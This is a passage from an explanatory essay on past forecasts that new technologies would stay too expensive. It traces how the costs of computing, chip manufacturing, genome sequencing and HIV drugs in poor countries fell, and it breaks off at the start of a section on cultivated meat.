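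The table uses Nordhaus's figures to compare the cost of a billion units. His printed cost for the 1950s is 100 times too high to fit his own growth rates, so the table uses the corrected figure.

| A billion units of calculation | Time | Cost in 2006 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, at 1950s wages | 139 working years | $3 million |
| Typical computer, 1950s | 2.4 hours | $764 |
| Typical computer, 2000 to 2006 | About a thousandth of a second | $0.00000014 |

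Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended a similar calculation to 2022, using the prices and test scores of processors. The rates of decline they found suggest that the cost fell by a further factor of about 24, to around six billionths of a dollar. A calculation that cost $1 in the 1950s costs roughly a hundred-billionth of a dollar today. These figures leave out software and programmers' wages, so the full cost of getting an answer has fallen less.

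Nobody in 1950 could have inferred this trend from past data. Nordhaus found that the cost of computing fell by a few per cent a year before the Second World War, and the decline sped up around 1944. From 1945 to 1980, the cost halved about every two years. Hartree had at most six years of evidence for the new rate, compared with a century for the old one.

### Which mistake mattered more

Hartree assumed that the cost of a calculation would stay roughly the same and that people would keep wanting the same calculations. The second assumption contributed more to his error about the number of machines. If Britain had only ever wanted the calculations of 1950, cheaper computing would have reduced the number of computers it needed, because a typical computer of the early 2000s could do in about 13 seconds what three 1950s machines did in a full year.

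Computers spread without individual machines having to become cheap. The IBM 650 sold in large numbers at its original rent. Bowden told the House of Lords in 1966 that "a large modern computer costs more than a large modern jet airliner", yet American customers had installed $5 billion worth of computers in 1964. He thought the amount of computing people needed was nearly doubling every year.

Over a longer period, the mistakes about cost and about uses are hard to separate, because many uses only made sense once computing was almost free. At 1950s rates, one second of work by a typical computer of the early 2000s would have cost about $640,000. Nobody would have paid that to write a letter or play a game. The uses that forecasters missed explain why businesses bought thousands of computers in the 1950s and early 1960s, but computers could not have reached homes without the fall in cost.

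Hartree's forecast, as Bowden remembered it, was wrong, and so was the IBM planners' $1,000 ceiling. Gordon Moore did much better in 1965, when he foresaw home computers and mobile phones, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. He started from a chart of the manufacturing cost per component on a chip, expected that cost to keep falling, and asked what people would do with cheap electronics.

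### The predicted economic end of chip progress

A chip is a piece of silicon carrying *transistors*, tiny electronic switches. Factories make many chips at once on a round silicon *wafer*. Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip. A related rule, Rock's law, holds that the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025). Moore attributed the rule to Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board.

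Moore himself came to worry about rising costs. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), he concluded that "financial realities" would increasingly set the pace of progress, though he did not predict when it would end. He recalled that a typical piece of factory equipment had cost about $12,000 when Intel started in 1968, and expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years of the paper. New plants were passing $2 billion, and he expected work on the first $3 billion plant to start by 1998. The industry's sales could not keep up for long, because at their past rate of growth they would reach 10% of the world's output by about 2025 and all of it by the middle of the century.

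In *Technology and Economics in the Semiconductor Industry* (1996), Dan and Jerry Hutcheson reported, and disputed, a widespread view that Intel's new billion-dollar factories were a sign that progress was close to its limits. Dan Hutcheson later noted, in Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*, that the cost of a factory had since risen tenfold without stopping progress.

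The clearest forecast with a date came in 2009 from Len Jelinek of the market research firm iSuppli. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing with a length in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre, and smaller numbers mean denser chips. Jelinek predicted that below about 18 to 20nm, manufacturing tools would be "too expensive to depreciate with volume production". In other words, a tool would wear out or go out of date before the chips it made had paid for it. From 2014, companies would have no economic reason to mass-produce anything finer, as Feldman (2009) reported in *The End of Moore's Law in Five Years?*

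This forecast failed almost at once. Intel was selling 14nm processors by the end of 2014, and Apple's phones later moved to 3nm chips. In late 2025, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began mass production at 2nm. These labels no longer match any single measurement on the chip, but the wires and transistors kept shrinking.

### How factories became dearer and transistors cheaper

If we ignore materials, labour and electricity, the cost of a transistor is

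c = F / (W · N)

Under Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while under Moore's law, the number of transistors on each wafer doubles every two. If each factory processes the same number of wafers in its lifetime, the factory cost per transistor halves every four years. After 20 years, a factory costs 32 times as much, but each wafer holds 1,024 times as many transistors, so the factory cost per transistor is a thirty-second of what it was.

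The owner must still sell all those wafers, for 32 times as much money in total. A forecast that factory costs would end progress therefore depended on demand not growing enough. Jelinek, like Hartree, underestimated what people would do with more computing.

Factory costs have also risen more slowly than Rock's law implies. The consultancy IBS estimated that a 2nm factory making 50,000 wafers a month would cost about $28 billion, according to TechSpot. Rock's law, applied to Intel's $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion plants of 1996, would give about $150 billion. Much of the actual increase bought more capacity. Moore's $2 billion plants handled about 5,000 wafers a week, each less than half the area of a modern wafer. The 2nm factory costs about 2.7 times as much as those plants per square centimetre of silicon, before adjusting for inflation.

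Rising costs did drive companies out of the business, and almost none can now afford to build a factory, though billions of people can afford the chips. About a dozen firms made the most advanced chips in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026, according to the consultancy Simon-Kucher. Many of the others now design chips and pay a *foundry* such as TSMC to make them. A foundry combines orders from many customers, which keeps its expensive machines busy and can spread its research costs over all of them.

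This works only for chips that sell in large numbers, because the cost of designing a new chip has risen too. The website Live in the Future gives IBS estimates of $51 million for a 28nm chip and $542 million for a 5nm one. Design adds about $5 to the cost of each 5nm chip if a company sells 100 million of them, and over $5,000 if it sells 100,000.

### Where the pattern has weakened

For decades the cost of a transistor fell by about 30% with each generation. A wafer with twice as many transistors can cost 40% more and still deliver that saving. In 2013 the consultancy McKinsey warned that economic conditions could end Moore's law. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, Milind Shah of Google later found that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at 28nm, which TSMC began mass-producing around 2012, and had stayed flat since.

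Figures for Apple's phone chips differ from Shah's. TechSpot reports that the price per square millimetre rose from $0.07 for the 28nm A7 to $0.25 for the 3nm A18 Pro, while the transistor count rose from one billion to 20 billion. Both chips cover roughly 100 square millimetres, so the price of a billion transistors fell 82%, from about $7 to $1.25. Six generations at the old rate would have cut it by 88%. The results may differ because Shah compared a fixed number of logic gates, whereas Apple's transistor counts include memory and other circuits, so it is unclear how much the trend had weakened by 3nm.

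The evidence that transistors have stopped getting cheaper is stronger at 2nm. TSMC says the new process fits about 15% more transistors into the same area, far short of doubling. A 2nm wafer costs about $30,000, according to TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per-wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025). If a 3nm wafer costs $20,000, as Design & Reuse reports, each transistor has become about 30% more expensive. PhoneArena cites a report that 3nm wafers already cost $25,000 to $27,000, in which case the change in price per transistor is between a 3% fall and a 4% rise. On either estimate, little or none of the usual saving remains. But these are prices, and TSMC has few competitors, so its own cost per transistor may have risen less, or fallen more, than the price.

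The cost of computing, as distinct from the cost of transistors, has continued to fall, but at very different rates for different chips. Coyle and Hampton compared ordinary processors with graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once and now run most AI models. The yearly falls in cost below are converted from their logarithmic rates.

| Period | Ordinary processors | GPUs |
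|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 36% | No data |
| 2005–2015 | 19% | 28% (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 17% |

The 3% rate of decline is an average of four tests, one of which showed costs rising. Without that test, the average would be about 9%, still well below the earlier rates. Progress in GPUs slowed much less, partly because designers can make a chip faster by tailoring it to one kind of work, even when each transistor costs as much as before.

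## Genome sequencing

A genome is the complete DNA of an organism, and sequencing it means reading the order of its chemical units, or *bases*. A human genome has about three billion bases. The cost of sequencing fell at a fairly steady rate for years, like the cost of computing, but then dropped more than 900-fold between October 2007 and October 2011.

### What the first human genome cost

The Human Genome Project, an international public effort, began in 1990 and finished in 2003. Estimates of its cost rose quickly while scientists were still debating the project. Wetterstrand and LoTempio report in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that in the mid-1980s its first proponents expected to spend about $100 million over 10 to 20 years. In 1988 the US National Academy of Sciences proposed spending $200 million a year for 15 years, a total of $3 billion, or about $1 per base.

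Many biologists thought the Human Genome Project would cost too much. The geneticist Sidney Kushner complained that articles supporting the project in October 1986 had not assessed its cost realistically (Kushner, in *Gene Sequencing*). He noted that nobody had yet sequenced the bacterium *E. coli*, whose genome is less than a hundredth the size of a human's. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore estimated that sequencing a human genome would take 100 years. That would have been about right if the technology had stayed as it was in 1985, according to *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology. Fifty-five scientists wrote to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in 1990 to oppose the project. All of them objected to the cost, according to Utz's *The Human Genome Project is simply a bad idea*. The neurobiologist John Hildebrand,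 one of the 55, wrote that society "cannot afford that kind of price tag".

Few of these objections were predictions that sequencing would stay too expensive to spread. The letter writers mostly thought the money would do more good in smaller projects, which could be true however cheap sequencing later became. The cancer researcher Robert Weinberg opposed the project even though he expected its technical problems to be solved soon (Weinberg, in *The Case Against Gene Sequencing*). Baltimore's estimate, which proved wrong, comes closest to such a prediction, because a century of skilled work implies a price that hardly anyone would pay more than once.

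The project cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, slightly under budget. Much of that paid for new technology, maps of the chromosomes and the genomes of other species. The working draft of the human sequence cost about $300 million, and finishing it cost another $150 million. Comparisons that start from $3 billion therefore exaggerate how far sequencing costs have fallen. David Dooling of Washington University in St. Louis also pointed out in Bio-IT World's *The Road to the $1,000 Genome* (2010) that the project's total included staff, machines and overheads, while the "$1,000 genome" people were then promising covered only chemicals and *flow cells*, the glass slides on which newer machines read DNA.

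### The $1,000 target

The $1,000 genome was a target for medicine. In 2002 the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that led the American side of the Human Genome Project, held a workshop on whether sequencing every patient at that price would improve care. According to NHGRI, the cost of sequencing had fallen by a constant percentage each year, from about $10 per base in 1990 to $0.09. At that rate, a genome would have cost $1,000 in about 2034.

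Companies promised much faster progress. At a conference in October 2002, Susan Hardin of VisiGen Biotechnologies said that in two to four years her company would be able to sequence a human genome within a couple of minutes (Pray, *A cheap personal genome*). Another speaker, Trevor Hawkins, expected the cost to fall to about $30,000 within two or three years.

In February 2004, when sequencing a genome cost $10 million to $50 million, NIH invited researchers to cut the cost to $100,000 within about five years (*Near-Term Technology Development for Genome Sequencing*, 2004). It also ran a parallel programme to reach $1,000 in about ten. Jeff Schloss, who ran the programme, said "I think the science is ready" (Anderson, in *NIH offers $1000 genome grant*). But according to the invitation, medicine was "very far away from being able to afford" whole genomes for individual patients, and most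 researchers in the field thought the existing method could not bring the cost much below $5 million.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | Mid-1980s | 100 years to sequence a human genome | Finished in 2003 |
| Hardin | 2002 | A genome in minutes by 2004 to 2006 | Still takes hours |
| Hawkins | 2002 | $30,000 by 2004 or 2005 | Reached in late 2010 |
| NIH | 2004 | $100,000 within five years | Reached in 2009 |
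| NIH | 2004 | $1,000 in about ten years | 2014 according to Illumina, 2019 in NHGRI's figures |

NIH's forecasts were good. Illumina, the leading maker of sequencing machines, announced in January 2014 that its new HiSeq X Ten system could sequence a genome for $1,000, although customers had to buy at least ten machines. The NHGRI-funded laboratories first reported a cost below $1,000 in November 2019.

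The $1,000 genome did not quite meet NIH's ultimate goal, which was a genome put together from scratch. Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that it "is really the $1000 alignment", because it depends on a finished human genome for comparison.

### How the new machines read DNA

The Human Genome Project used a method that the British biochemist Frederick Sanger published in 1977. An enzyme makes many copies of a DNA fragment, and altered bases stop the copying at random points, so the copies have every possible length. Each of the four kinds of altered base carries a different dye. The copies move through a thin tube, shortest first, and a detector records the colour of each as it passes, which gives the order of the bases.

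Each tube reads one fragment at a time, typically 500 to 600 bases long. To assemble a genome, laboratories had to read each part of it about six times, or 18 billion bases in total, which took roughly 33 million fragments.

The method that replaced it, *sequencing by synthesis*, has no tubes. Technicians attach millions of fragments to a surface. The machine adds dyed bases, one of which attaches to the next position on each fragment, then photographs the surface, removes the dyes and starts again. Every photograph records one more base of every fragment. This changes what determines the cost:

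cost per base = cost of a run / (fragments read × bases read per fragment)

Older sequencing machines needed twice as many tubes to read twice as many fragments at once. Manufacturers of newer machines can pack the fragments more closely instead, and a run still costs about the same in chemicals and machine time. Transistors became cheaper in much the same way.

But the new machines read only 75 to 150 bases of each fragment. Laboratories had to read each part of the genome about 30 times instead of six, and such short pieces are hard to assemble. Instead of assembling them, software matches each piece to its place in the reference sequence that the Human Genome Project produced.

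In 2004, NIH had identified sequencing by synthesis as a likely route to a 100-fold reduction in cost. It expected a 10,000-fold reduction to need something more radical, such as reading a DNA molecule as it passes through a tiny hole called a nanopore. Sequencing by synthesis went on to achieve both reductions.

### Why the earlier trend gave the wrong forecast

From 2001 onwards, NHGRI collected cost reports from the laboratories it funded. The reports covered labour, chemicals, overheads and machines, with the price of each machine spread over three years. The table compares NHGRI's cost per genome with what it would have been if the average rate of decline from September 2001 to October 2007 had continued.

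| Date | NHGRI's figure | Earlier trend continued |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million | – |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | $7.1 million |
| October 2008 | $343,000 | $4.7 million |
| October 2009 | $70,300 | $3.1 million |
| October 2011 | $7,740 | $1.3 million |
| January 2015 | $3,970 | $326,000 |
| May 2022 | $562 | $14,400 |

Before October 2007, sequencing costs fell by about 35% a year, a little faster than Moore's law. Anyone who extended that trend would have overestimated the cost four years later by a factor of 168 and expected the $1,000 genome in 2028.

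The figures are estimates for a genome of human size. For most of the 2000s the laboratories were sequencing other species, such as the chicken and the honeybee, and NHGRI multiplied their cost per base by the number of bases that sequencing a human genome would require. It raised that number in 2008 to allow for shorter reads, so a failure to account for them does not explain the sudden drop. But the later figures are for matching a genome to the reference sequence, which is easier than what the laboratories were doing in 2001.

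An experience curve would have predicted the cost of sequencing more accurately than a trend over time, but its forecast would still have been far too high. Between 2001 and 2007, the cost per base fell by about 40% with each doubling of the laboratories' total output. That total then grew about 870-fold in four years. At the same learning rate, and allowing for the extra reading, a genome would have cost about $255,000 in October 2011, 33 times the actual cost. Nobody could have made this forecast in 2007, because it depends on growth in output that came only after the new machines had made sequencing cheap.

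Both methods failed because the data up to 2007 came entirely from Sanger sequencing. The researchers who thought Sanger sequencing would stop getting cheaper at around $5 million may well have been right, since the last figure for it was $7.1 million. But they would have been wrong to assume that no other method could cost less.

A forecaster could have found better evidence in the research grants. In October 2004, NHGRI awarded more than $38 million to 18 sets of projects, and NHGRI (2004) described several that aimed to build machines that would read thousands or millions of DNA fragments at once. Companies had begun selling some of these machines by August 2007, and NHGRI's *New Grants Bolster Efforts to Generate Faster* said they had great potential to bring the cost of sequencing a genome down to $100,000. The cost series was still at $8.9 million for July because it did not include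 the new machines until January 2008.

Looking at laboratory work does not guarantee a good forecast. Hardin and Hawkins knew the technology far better than most people, but their forecasts were much too optimistic. NIH had the advantage of not needing any particular company to succeed.

Costs have fallen more slowly since 2011, by about 22% a year. They roughly halved between January 2012 and January 2015, then dropped by two-thirds in six months when the HiSeq X Ten came into use. Illumina had few serious competitors in this period. A laboratory's costs include Illumina's profit, so the cost of making the chemicals and machines may have fallen earlier than laboratories' costs did.

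### What a genome costs now

NHGRI's published series ends in May 2022, and since then the best-known figures have come from manufacturers. Illumina promised a $200 genome when it announced its NovaSeq X machines in 2022. In February 2025 Ultima Genomics, a smaller American competitor, announced an $80 genome.

These prices mainly cover the chemicals and flow cells for a machine that runs at full capacity. The larger NovaSeq X had a list price of about $1.25 million and could sequence over 20,000 genomes a year. Spread over three years, that price adds about $20 to each genome at full use, but more than $800 at a hospital that sequences only 500 patients a year.

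The advertised prices also leave out collecting the sample, checking the results and interpreting them. NHGRI says its broader measure excludes quality assessment and interpretation too, along with project management.

### The $100,000 analysis

In 2010 Elaine Mardis, a genome scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, published a commentary called "The $1,000 genome, the $100,000 analysis?" She feared that doctors would get cheap sequences but need slow, expensive manual work to interpret them, and she called for software that could do much of the initial analysis.

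A typical person's DNA differs from the reference sequence in four to five million places. Software can discard most of these differences because they are common in healthy people. Specialists then have to use the patient's symptoms, family history and the latest research to judge whether any of the remaining differences explains the illness.

The blog post *Congratulations on reaching the $1000 genome* (August 2012) called the idea of a $100,000 clinical analysis preposterous. It argued that people were confusing medicine with research. A scientist may spend years on a tumour's genome to learn something new about cancer, while a doctor usually needs to check whether the patient has a change that researchers already understand. But in Dark Daily's *Is Illumina's $1,000 Genome a Realty* (2014), a diagnostics expert said that few patients could get a whole-genome analysis "because the interpretation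 costs are so high".

Katharina Schwarze and colleagues (2020) found that the full cost of diagnosing a rare disease at an Oxford laboratory, which usually meant sequencing the patient and both parents, was about £7,050. About two-thirds of that went on chemicals and other consumables, so interpretation cost far less than Mardis had feared. In the United States, Medicare, the public insurer for older people, lists a payment of about $5,000 for sequencing and analysing a genome. That is nine times NHGRI's last figure, though the difference also includes the laboratory's profit and the cost of meeting stricter standards for medical tests. The $100,000 analysis did not become normal, but interpretation and other clinical work still make a diagnosis cost much more than a sequence.

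### Who gets sequenced

Cheap sequencing has spread widely in research. UK Biobank, a British health study, has sequenced about 490,000 volunteers, and the American programme All of Us has sequenced more than 400,000. At the 2001 cost per genome, UK Biobank's sequencing alone would have cost about $47 trillion.

Use in medicine is much patchier. England's National Health Service offers whole-genome sequencing for certain cancers and rare diseases, and in June 2025 the government announced a plan to sequence every newborn in England within ten years. In the United States, Michigan's public insurance programme for people on low incomes began covering rapid sequencing for critically ill babies in 2021, and California's followed in 2022. Insurers have a strong reason to cover these babies, because a quick diagnosis can save weeks of intensive care. Coverage for other patients depends on the insurer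 and the illness. Expense and poor access have limited growth in many places, according to The Jackson Laboratory's *Genomic medicine into the 2020s and beyond*.

The forecast that sequencing would stay too expensive has failed for research, because researchers comparing thousands of people mainly need the sequences, which are now cheap. It remains undecided for ordinary patients, who need a diagnosis, because some of the cost may have moved to another step instead of disappearing.

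The cost of assembly largely disappeared because the Human Genome Project put one genome together and every later patient can use the result. But someone has to do at least part of the interpretation again for each patient. That expense was easy to overlook when sequencing cost millions, but it becomes a large part of the bill when sequencing costs $100. Suppose sequencing accounts for $5,000 of a $7,000 test. If sequencing falls to $100, the test still costs $2,100, and making sequencing free would lower that by less than 5%.

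The supply of specialists may also limit use. The United States has fewer than 5,000 genetic counsellors, and Laura Hercher told GEN that routine genomic medicine would meet a "hard cap" if it relied on genetic professionals to explain the results. Spending half an hour with each of the country's 340 million people would take all the counsellors about 19 years. Cheaper sequencing machines could not raise that limit, but better software, or family doctors trained to handle simple results, could.

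## HIV drugs in poor countries

HIV drugs became cheap in poor countries mainly because new companies started selling them, whereas genome sequencing became cheap because engineers found a better method. Since the mid-1990s, doctors have treated HIV with *combination therapy*, usually three drugs that patients take every day for life. HIV quickly evolves resistance to a single drug but rarely to three at once, so the treatment can keep a once fatal infection under control for decades.

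In 2000, combination therapy cost more than $10,000 a year. The *Consensus Statement on Antiretroviral Treatment for AIDS in Poor Countries* (2001), by Harvard faculty members, estimated that about 10,000 of the 25 million Africans with HIV were receiving this treatment. In Malawi, 30 of the 800,000 people with HIV were receiving it.

### The case that Africa could not afford treatment

In a 2000 paper, Evan Wood and colleagues estimated that treating a quarter of adults with HIV in sub-Saharan Africa would cost $19 billion. According to aidsmap, they assumed the therapy cost $2,900. A year later, an Indian company offered it for $350, which would have lowered the estimate to about $2.3 billion.

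Other objections had little to do with price. Andrew Natsios, who ran the US government's aid agency, opposed supplying the drugs in 2001. He argued that Africans "don't know what Western time is" and so could not take pills on schedule, according to a critical statement from Rep. Schakowsky's office. His objection would have applied even if the drugs were free, so it was not a prediction that they would stay too expensive. It was also a poor argument, because patients in small programmes in Haiti and Senegal were already managing the treatment well.

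*HIV prevention before HAART in sub-Saharan Africa* (Marseille, Hofmann and Kahn, 2002) made the most careful economic argument for putting prevention ahead of HAART, also called combination therapy. It compared what each cost per year of healthy life gained. Treatment cost $350, while six kinds of prevention, including safe blood supplies and drugs that stop mothers infecting their babies, cost $12.50 on average. That made prevention 28 times as cost-effective.

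The comparison used assumptions that favored treatment. According to UCSF (2002), the university where Marseille and Kahn worked, the $350 was the lowest generic price. It excluded the cost of clinics, staff and tests, and the calculation assumed that patients never missed a dose. An adequate response to the epidemic also needed at least $9.2 billion a year, but donors had committed only $1.96 billion to the new Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Marseille and colleagues therefore recommended spending most of the next increase on prevention and using the drugs mainly in demonstration projects.

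Peter Piot of UNAIDS (the United Nations AIDS programme), Debrework Zewdie of the World Bank and Tomris Türmen of the World Health Organization replied in *Costing AIDS by prevention alone is simplistic*. They pointed out that the ratio had been more than 200 to 1 two years earlier and would probably be far lower in another two. Buying more drugs could lower the price by attracting more suppliers. They also expected a shortage of clinics and staff to replace money as the main limit.

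The pessimists were right that health budgets were too small to pay for the drugs. The Harvard statement reported that governments in Ghana, Nigeria and Tanzania spent $8 or less per person on health each year. In a country where 5% of the population had HIV, treating everyone infected would have required spending $520 per citizen on drugs at the American price, and $17.50 per citizen at a price of $350 per patient. Clinics were also an obstacle. The Harvard group, which supported treatment, estimated that drugs would cost about $500 per patient and that a closely supervised programme with tests and research would cost $1,123 per patient.

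### How the price fell

The drugs improved over time, so the later prices in the table are for better treatment.

| Date | Source of the drugs | Price per patient per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Patent holders, in the United States | Over $10,000 |
| Early 2001 | Patent holders, discounted for Senegal | $1,008 to $1,821 |
| February 2001 | Cipla's offer to charities | $350 |
| Spring 2003 | Cheapest Indian maker | $201 |
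| 2007 | Clinton Foundation deal for a newer pill | $339 |
| 2013 | Generic makers, recommended first treatment | Just under $100 |
| 2023 | Global Fund deal for a newer pill | Under $45 |

The discounts for Senegal came from an agreement between UNAIDS and five large drug companies. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination of three drugs for $350 to charities, $600 to governments and $1,200 to private buyers, as Treatment Action Group's *African Epistle* recounts. The same combination cost about $10,400 in the United States, according to *AIDS Triple Therapy for Less than $1 a Day* (2001) by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that was one of the groups to which Cipla made the offer. Cipla could legally copy the drugs because India then granted patents on ways of making medicines but not on the medicines themselves.

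Other generic makers soon undercut Cipla. MSF's *Untangling the Web of Price Reductions* (2003) found two Indian companies charging $201 and $209, while the patent holders' lowest price was $727.

Patents still prevented many countries from buying the copies. Thirty-nine drug companies had sued to stop South Africa from importing cheaper medicines, but they dropped the case in April 2001 under public pressure. That November the members of the World Trade Organization declared that patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health. Cipla had offered patent holders a 5% royalty in return for permission to make their drugs. Voluntary licences of this kind became common, especially after the Medicines Patent Pool opened in 2010 to negotiate them for many generic makers at once.

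Patent holders had few sales to lose by making concessions in Africa. Five rich countries accounted for more than 90% of the $3.8 billion spent on AIDS medicines in 2000, according to *Lifting the Curtain on the Real Costs of Making AIDS Drugs* (Petersen, 2001). Companies did worry, though, that cheap pills would be shipped back to rich countries.

Pooled buying lowered prices further. The Clinton Foundation combined orders from many countries, so manufacturers could plan for large volumes. By 2007 it had negotiated a price of $339 for a newer three-drug pill, according to the 2007 edition of *Untangling the Web of Price Reductions*. MSF (2013) reported that the price of a first treatment had fallen by 99% since 2000, and said competition among generic makers was instrumental in the decline.

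Donors paid for most of the orders. In 2003 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years to treat two million people, according to Center for Global Development's *How Economists got Africa’s AIDS Epidemic Wrong*. This programme, PEPFAR, and the Global Fund gave generic makers a market that African governments could not have provided. Kapstein and Busby (2011), in *Making Markets for Merit Goods*, credit the fall in prices to generic competition and to drug companies charging poor countries less, and say growing aid helped expand treatment. By 2016, 17 million people were on treatment, according to MSF (2016). The total is now 32.1 million, of whom 29 million live in developing countries, according to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026). About 80% of everyone with HIV is now on treatment.

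### How far price was from unit cost

Readers can use Petersen's figures from April 2001 to compare drug prices with the cost of the chemicals. Combivir combines two HIV drugs in one pill.

| Cost of a year's supply | Stavudine | Combivir |
|---|---|---|
| Patent holder's US price | $3,400 | $7,000 |
| Patent holder's offer in Africa | $55 | $730 |
| Cipla's finished pills | $40 | $275 |
| Active ingredients | $23 | $240 |

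The American price was about 30 times Cipla's for the full combination, 85 times for stavudine and 25 times for Combivir. Rivals were charging about $200 two years later, so Cipla was probably not selling at a loss to win attention when it charged $350.

The drugs were also getting cheaper to make. Bulk stavudine fell from $6,000–$10,000 a kilogram in 1999 to $800–$1,000 by 2001. A kilogram treats 34 people for a year, so the annual cost of the ingredient per patient fell from about $180–$290 to $24–$29. This was partly because Brazil had been buying large amounts since 1998 to make pills in government factories. Manufacturers also learned to waste less. ACIC, a Canadian company, had once needed four kilograms of raw material to make one kilogram of AZT, and now needed about one.

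The drug companies replied that their prices also paid for research, which their trade association put at $500 million per drug. That cost is real, but it is the same whether a drug reaches one million people or thirty million. It was a reason for somebody to pay high prices, as buyers in rich countries did, but it did not mean that treating one more patient in Malawi had to cost thousands of dollars.

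Forecasters who relied on prices like the $2,900 in Wood's paper therefore mistook a price set by patents for the cost of making the drugs. In 2000 they could have avoided this mistake by checking what Brazil was paying for ingredients. Forecasters can make the same mistake wherever a few sellers control access, as AI companies do with their best models.

Marseille and colleagues started from Cipla's price, so they did not make this mistake, but they underestimated the full cost of treatment. In 2011 two of them reported that treatment still cost about $600 per person a year, mostly for things other than the drugs (Kahn, Marseille and colleagues, in *Cost-Effectiveness of Antiretroviral Therapy for Prevention*). Treatment spread anyway because the budget grew. Asterisk's *PEPFAR and the Costs of Cost-Benefit Analysis* argues that PEPFAR raised new money, which Congress would probably not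 have given for other health programmes. In cost-ceiling terms, Marseille and colleagues misjudged the threshold P, the amount buyers would pay.

Their ranking of treatment and prevention is harder to refute. A bigger budget does not change which use of a dollar saves more lives, and nobody knows what PEPFAR's money would have achieved if Congress had approved the same sum for prevention. The Center for Global Development's *Did Economists Really Get Africa’s AIDS Epidemic “Analytically Wrong”?* warns that readers may conclude from PEPFAR's success that such comparisons are useless. But lower drug prices did shrink prevention's advantage, as Piot and colleagues had predicted. Substituting the 2003 drug price into the 2002 calculation lowers the ratio from 28 to 16, and a price of $45 lowers it to less than 4.

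### Lenacapavir

The gap between price and unit cost is even wider for lenacapavir, an injection that people without HIV take twice a year to avoid infection. It nearly eliminated new infections in two trials. Gilead Sciences, the American company that developed it, lists it at $28,218 a year in the US. On 2 November 2026 American regulators approved the first generic version, which will cost about $40 a year in 120 low- and middle-income countries, according to ABC News' *Approval of cheap version of HIV-prevention shot raises hopes in low-income countries* (2026).

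Fairhead, Fortunak and colleagues (2026), in *Generic Lenacapavir HIV Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis could be Produced for $25 Per Person*, estimated the cost of producing lenacapavir from suppliers' prices for the starting chemicals. They added the costs of synthesis, formulation and labour, a 30% profit, and tax. They estimated $35 to $46 per person a year if manufacturers supplied two million people, and $25 if they supplied five million. The American price is about 700 times the generic price and 1,100 times the $25 estimate.

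Poor countries waited much less time for cheap lenacapavir than they had for cheap combination therapy. Gilead gave six generic makers royalty-free licences while its patents were still in force. The first generic shipment reached Zambia in November 2026, a year after Gilead's own product arrived in sub-Saharan Africa, according to The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026). But the licences exclude some middle-income countries, including Brazil and Mexico, where the patents still affect the price.

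The $40 also leaves out the tablets people take when they start, which cost another $17. Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026) warns that a lack of generic tablets could hold back the injections. By October 2026, 175,000 people in nine African countries had received lenacapavir, less than 1% of the 20 million people worldwide who the Clinton Health Access Initiative thinks need preventive drugs. It is too early to say whether lenacapavir will spread.

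Even at $40, lenacapavir costs more per year of life saved than expanding HIV treatment. *Optimising scale-up of injectable lenacapavir for HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis in South Africa* (Jamieson, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) estimates that lenacapavir would cost $2,301 to $3,567 per year of life saved, compared with $577 for expanding treatment. The 2002 comparison covered much cheaper kinds of prevention, so this estimate does not overturn it, but treatment is no longer the expensive option it once was.

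### Cheap drugs without buyers

International HIV aid fell by 18% in 2025, according to UNAIDS. Poor and middle-income countries now have $4.3 billion less than they need, and about 446,000 fewer people received preventive drugs in 2025 than in 2024 (Global Issues' *Decades of gains against AIDS could unravel as HIV funding dries up*, 2026). Pills for those people would have cost about $18 million a year at the $41 per person that South Africa pays, so the price of the drugs was a small part of the problem. Programmes lost the outreach workers and clinics that found people at risk, tested them and supplied the pills. Some of the decline also came from the US government's decision in early 2025 to restrict which groups could get preventive drugs with its money.

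Treatment has held up better, and UNAIDS reports that it is still expanding, though slowly and unevenly. But testing for advanced HIV disease fell by 35% across six countries in 2025, and UNAIDS warns that the worst effects of the cuts may still be to come.

The forecast that HIV treatment would stay too expensive to spread in poor countries was wrong. The Harvard statement predicted more narrowly that, without aid, treatment would "always be more expensive than poor countries can afford". South Africa now pays for most of its own programme, which is more than the statement predicted it could afford. Whether other poor countries could do the same is still unclear. Foreign money supplies 94% of HIV funding in Mozambique and up to 98% in Nigeria, but this doesn't prove that their governments couldn't pay. At $45 each, drugs for the about two million Nigerians with HIV would cost around $90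 million a year, or roughly 40 cents per citizen, although staff, tests and clinics would cost considerably more.

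## Cultivated meat

HIV drugs could become cheap because patent holders charged many times what the pills cost to make. But cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells in tanks, has usually cost far more to make than shoppers would pay. Two engineering studies in 2021 estimated how far that cost could fall, one to $37 a kilogram and the other to about $6.

### How companies grow meat in tanks

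Technicians take cells from an animal and choose ones that divide well. They put these in a *medium*, a liquid of sugar, vitamins and amino acids (the building blocks of protein). As the cells multiply, they move them into larger and larger *bioreactors*, tanks that control temperature, oxygen and acidity. The last tank yields a paste of cells that a food company can turn into nuggets or mince. A steak takes more work, because the cells have to mature into muscle and fat, often on an edible scaffold.

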